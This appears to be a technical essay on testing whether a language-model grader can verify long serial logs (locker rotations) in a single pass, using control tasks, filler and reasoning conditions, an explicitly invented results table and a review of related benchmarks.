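The task needs single steps that a language model finds easy. The rotation tables that He and colleagues used are a poor choice, since Qwen3 failed on them even where counting would have given the answer. An easier task is to check a log of moves among six lockers, each of which holds a different object. The log lists 60 moves, and each move shifts the contents of three lockers in a circle, for example from 2 to 5, 5 to 6 and 6 to 2. At certain points the log also includes a list of what every locker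 contains, and the grader must decide whether all of these lists are correct. Moves among five of the lockers can produce every rearrangement in A5, so following the log takes at least as much depth as the A5 word problem.

The tester sets the number of dependent steps by stating the contents after every 1, 3, 15 or 60 moves. A placeholder with the same number of tokens replaces each omitted statement, so all the logs are equally long and have the same number of moves to check. Only the number of rounds of pairing differs, at one, two, four and six respectively.

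The control uses the same wording, but every move turns either lockers 1 to 3 or lockers 4 to 6. The order of the moves then doesn't affect the result, so the grader only has to count the turns in each group.

In half of the logs, the tester picks one move at random, carries it out in the wrong direction and continues correctly from there. Every later statement is wrong about exactly three lockers. This is also true in the control, so the errors are equally large in both tasks.

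The grader judges each log under three conditions. With no reasoning, it gives its verdict as the first token. With full reasoning, it has enough tokens to work through all 60 moves. With filler, it gets a row of dots as long as the reasoning it wrote for the same log.

The tester records the true-accept rate (the share of sound logs that the grader accepts) separately from the false-accept rate (the share of faulty logs that it accepts), because averaging the two can hide a bias. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports a base model's verdicts on whether a property holds for a program. Between programs of up to 25 lines and programs of 101 to 200 lines, the model's accuracy on violations fell from 80.8% to 30.4%, while its accuracy on programs where the property held stayed fairly stable. Guessing would have caught about half of the violations in the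 long programs, so the model had a strong tendency to accept and was not just guessing.

A tester should also repeat the experiment with a second wording, because wording can affect the result. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) found that some models did far better on a sequence of changes written in one text format than on the same sequence written as spreadsheet cells.

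### A worked example

Suppose each combination of task, gap and condition has 200 sound logs and 200 faulty ones. The standard error of a true-accept or false-accept rate is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, when the rate is 50%, and 2.1 points when it is 90%. The standard error of overall accuracy, which averages the sound and faulty logs, is at most 2.5 points. The experiment needs 9,600 verdicts but only 800 logs, because the same log can appear with every gap.

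The results below are invented. Each entry gives the true-accept rate and then the false-accept rate, in percent.

| Task and condition | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 15 | Gap of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, no reasoning | 96 / 5 | 94 / 8 | 71 / 42 | 55 / 53 |
| Serial, filler | 96 / 5 | 95 / 7 | 73 / 41 | 54 / 55 |
| Serial, full reasoning | 97 / 3 | 97 / 3 | 95 / 4 | 93 / 5 |
| Control, no reasoning | 96 / 5 | 95 / 6 | 94 / 7 | 93 / 8 |
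| Control, filler | 96 / 4 | 95 / 6 | 95 / 7 | 93 / 7 |
| Control, full reasoning | 97 / 3 | 97 / 3 | 96 / 4 | 95 / 4 |

Without reasoning, accuracy on the serial logs falls from 95.5% at a gap of 1 to 51% at a gap of 60, while accuracy on the control falls only from 95.5% to 92.5%. The drop is 41.5 points larger on the serial logs, with a standard error of about 3 points. Reasoning brings accuracy at the longest gap back to 94%. Filler raises accuracy at a gap of 15 from 64.5% to 66%, which could easily be chance. Even a modest real gain would be compatible with a depth limit, since filler can help a model use its layers more efficiently.

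This is the pattern a depth limit would produce, and the grader's failure length is somewhere between 15 and 60 moves. Real results will probably be less clear. The difference between the two drops depends on four accuracies and can have a standard error of up to 5 points, so a difference of less than 10 points is weak evidence.

### Telling a depth limit from other failures

| Cause | Serial logs, no reasoning | Control, no reasoning | Filler | Full reasoning |
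|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little depth | worse as gaps grow | flat | does not help | restores accuracy |
| Weak reading of long inputs | poor at every gap | poor at every gap | does not help | helps only partly |
| Learning failure | worse as gaps grow | often worse too | helps little | usually restores accuracy |
| Careless judging | many false accepts even at a gap of 1 | the same | does not help | depends on whether the grader recomputes the moves |

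If the grader has trouble reading long logs, its results suffer at every gap size, because all the logs are equally long. To confirm that this is the problem, the tester can compare 60-move logs with gaps of 15 to 15-move logs with a single gap of 15. Each gap has the same number of dependent steps, so any difference in the results comes from the amount of text.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison. The researchers had models keep a running sum over many turns and replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones. Accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. When the researchers put errors into the earlier answers, accuracy fell further, though not for reasoning models.

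A learning failure is the hardest explanation to tell apart from a depth limit, since the control may stay accurate only because counting is easier to learn. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested language models on graphs in which several equally long branches leave a central point. The model is given the end of one branch and must name that branch's first point without writing anything else. Models trained only on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems went on to solve problems of up to eight steps. Those models had enough layers for eight steps, so the others must have failed to learn the method.

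A tester who can train the grader should train it on logs with short gaps and then test it on longer ones. If the length at which it fails increases while the number of layers stays the same, a depth limit did not cause the original failure. A tester who can't train the grader can conclude only that it does not do this work in one pass, which is often all an operator needs to know.

Careless judging is visible at a gap of 1, where every check involves a single move. At longer gaps, careless judging can look like a depth limit, because a grader that cannot follow the moves may accept nearly everything, just as a careless one may.

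### Existing tests that come close

The closest existing test is StateBench, which *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* introduced. Each problem lists changes to several variables, and the model must give or choose their final values. The hardest version includes swaps between variables, which are serial in the same way as the locker moves. The researchers made an easier version of each of these problems by replacing the swaps with additions to a variable. The additions between overwrites can go in any order, so this version works as a control. Two further versions only overwrite variables with new values or leave them constant.

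The researchers trained transformers with 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 changes. The transformers learned the versions without swaps but did not fully learn the one with swaps, as a depth limit would predict. Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did well on overwriting but fell to chance on additions as well as swaps once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The additions need little depth, so something else must have contributed. The length of the text is an obvious candidate because it grows with the number of changes. StateBench also has no filler condition and no task that requires a verdict on submitted work.

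*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) kept the program the same and changed its input so that it ran for longer. It tested three models with reasoning on and off, using 400 cases in each cell. With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 93.0% of outputs correctly on the shorter runs and 77.0% on the longer ones. With reasoning at its minimum setting, it scored 46.2% and 32.9%.

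For one model, reasoning added 47 points on the shorter runs and 44 on the longer ones. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gain fell from 70 points to 31. A depth limit alone would make the gain larger on longer runs. But both models failed on most of the shorter runs without reasoning, so the test may have missed the range in which a depth limit would show. Chen, Bucur and colleagues also caution that a longer run changes the program's path, its values and the form of its output. Their test has no control task in which order doesn't matter and no condition that replaces reasoning with filler text, and the models don't give verdicts.

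Sinha and colleagues tested models on a running sum, whose total doesn't depend on the order of addition, and they had no serial task to compare it with. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, completed more than 100. This failure doesn't show a depth limit, because looking up and adding four numbers takes very little depth. Better accuracy with reasoning is therefore weak evidence of such a limit unless the model stays accurate on a control task without reasoning.

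In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% on the shortest procedures to 20% on the longest. Some models stopped before the last step or never gave an answer. Most of the models could reason at length, so the decline reflects how reliably they carry out a long procedure more than what they can compute in one pass. The text also gets longer as the number of steps grows. The test has no filler condition and no control in which the order of the steps doesn't matter, and the models don't give verdicts.

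*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* adds a useful check, a baseline that ignores every change and answers from the initial state. After ten changes in one task, this baseline was right 52% of the time. Llama 3 70B also scored 52% without reasoning, no better than ignoring the changes, and 84% with reasoning. Each figure comes from only 50 cases, which gives a standard error of about 7 points at 52%. The text also grows with the number of changes in this test, and there is no filler condition.

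*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) separates the number of steps from the complexity of the situation by replacing the early steps with the situation they led to. Models did better on the remaining steps, even though they started from a more complex situation. But the replacement also removes text, so it does not separate the effect of dependent steps from that of text length.

*StepBench* (2026) is unusual in testing error detection, and it uses real-world procedures. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at finding an incorrect step rose from 68.5% on procedures with four steps to 80.3% on those with nine or more. Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell from 51.1% at three steps to 42.5% at seven or eight. A longer procedure gives a grader more context as well as more to check, so length is a poor measure of how much serial work a procedure contains.

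### What a finite test cannot certify

A grader that passes every item in a test can still be wrong on other items. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) examines how many labelled examples a tester who sees only inputs and outputs needs to prove that a model computes exactly the right function.

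Suppose a circuit of threshold gates, of depth at least two, gives the right verdict on every n-bit input. If the circuit under test may have one more gate than this one at the same depth, the tester has to try all 2^n inputs to be certain that the tested circuit is right. The extra gate can respond to a single input and reverse the verdict on that input alone. There is one such faulty circuit for every input, and each test rules out only one of them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis proved a similar result for idealised transformers, where the addition is one attention head in the last layer and six more numbers in each internal vector.

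The right circuit and the faulty ones are equally deep, so the theorem is not about a lack of depth. It also covers every function that the larger architecture could compute, including many that training may never produce. Finally, it concerns near-perfect correctness, whereas a polynomial number of well-chosen examples is enough to show that the error rate is below some fixed level, such as 1%.

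For a single grader, random sampling gives a similar guarantee. If the grader makes no mistakes on 400 random logs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on logs of that kind is below 0.75%. But there are about 10^96 possible lists of 60 serial locker moves, so at that rate it could still misjudge about 10^94 of them.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also found rare errors in trained models. They trained small transformers to accept or reject claimed sums of two binary numbers, which is a shallow grading task. They trained 150 models at each of three lengths, then ran further tests on those that had passed extensive checks without a mistake. With 10-bit numbers, ten of these models still made errors on new sums, typically about five each out of roughly three million, and no two models failed on the same sum. A random sample would need to cover about 96% of the test set to have a 95% chance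 of exposing all ten. Errors this rare hardly matter for ordinary submissions, but they could matter if an author searches for work that the grader wrongly accepts.

No finite test settles what happens at other lengths either. A good result on 60 moves does not guarantee one on 600.

### Choosing what to do

Before acting on the results, an operator should measure how often serial gaps of each length occur in real submissions. If both error rates are acceptable at the lengths that occur, the operator can keep the single-pass grader. If the grader does badly on the control or at a gap of 1, extra depth is unlikely to help, and the operator should try a clearer format or a different grader.

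If the grader is accurate at short gaps but fails at longer ones, the easiest remedy is usually to require complete traces, since the author has often computed the intermediate results anyway. In the worked example, a statement after every third move would be enough, because at that gap the grader still accepts 94% of sound logs and only 8% of faulty ones.

When authors can't supply the missing steps, the operator can let the grader reason, provided that reasoning restores accuracy in the test. *CWM* (2025) reports that Meta's Code World Model predicted program outputs better when it first reasoned or wrote out the execution line by line, so instructing the grader to write down the state after each step may help. The test should use the same token budget the grader will have in practice. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics*, some reasoning models' accuracy dropped sharply on programs of 201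 to 400 lines because they ran out of tokens before giving a verdict.

If reasoning also fails at the gaps that matter, an ordinary program should do the serial work, though a model may have to write that program and can get it wrong. *DuET* (2026) compared the two approaches for GPT-4-Turbo, an older model. On runs of up to about 100 steps, the model often predicted outputs better by working through pseudocode itself than by writing and running code. An operator can make the same comparison with the locker logs by having the grader write a checking program and counting that program's wrong verdicts at each gap.
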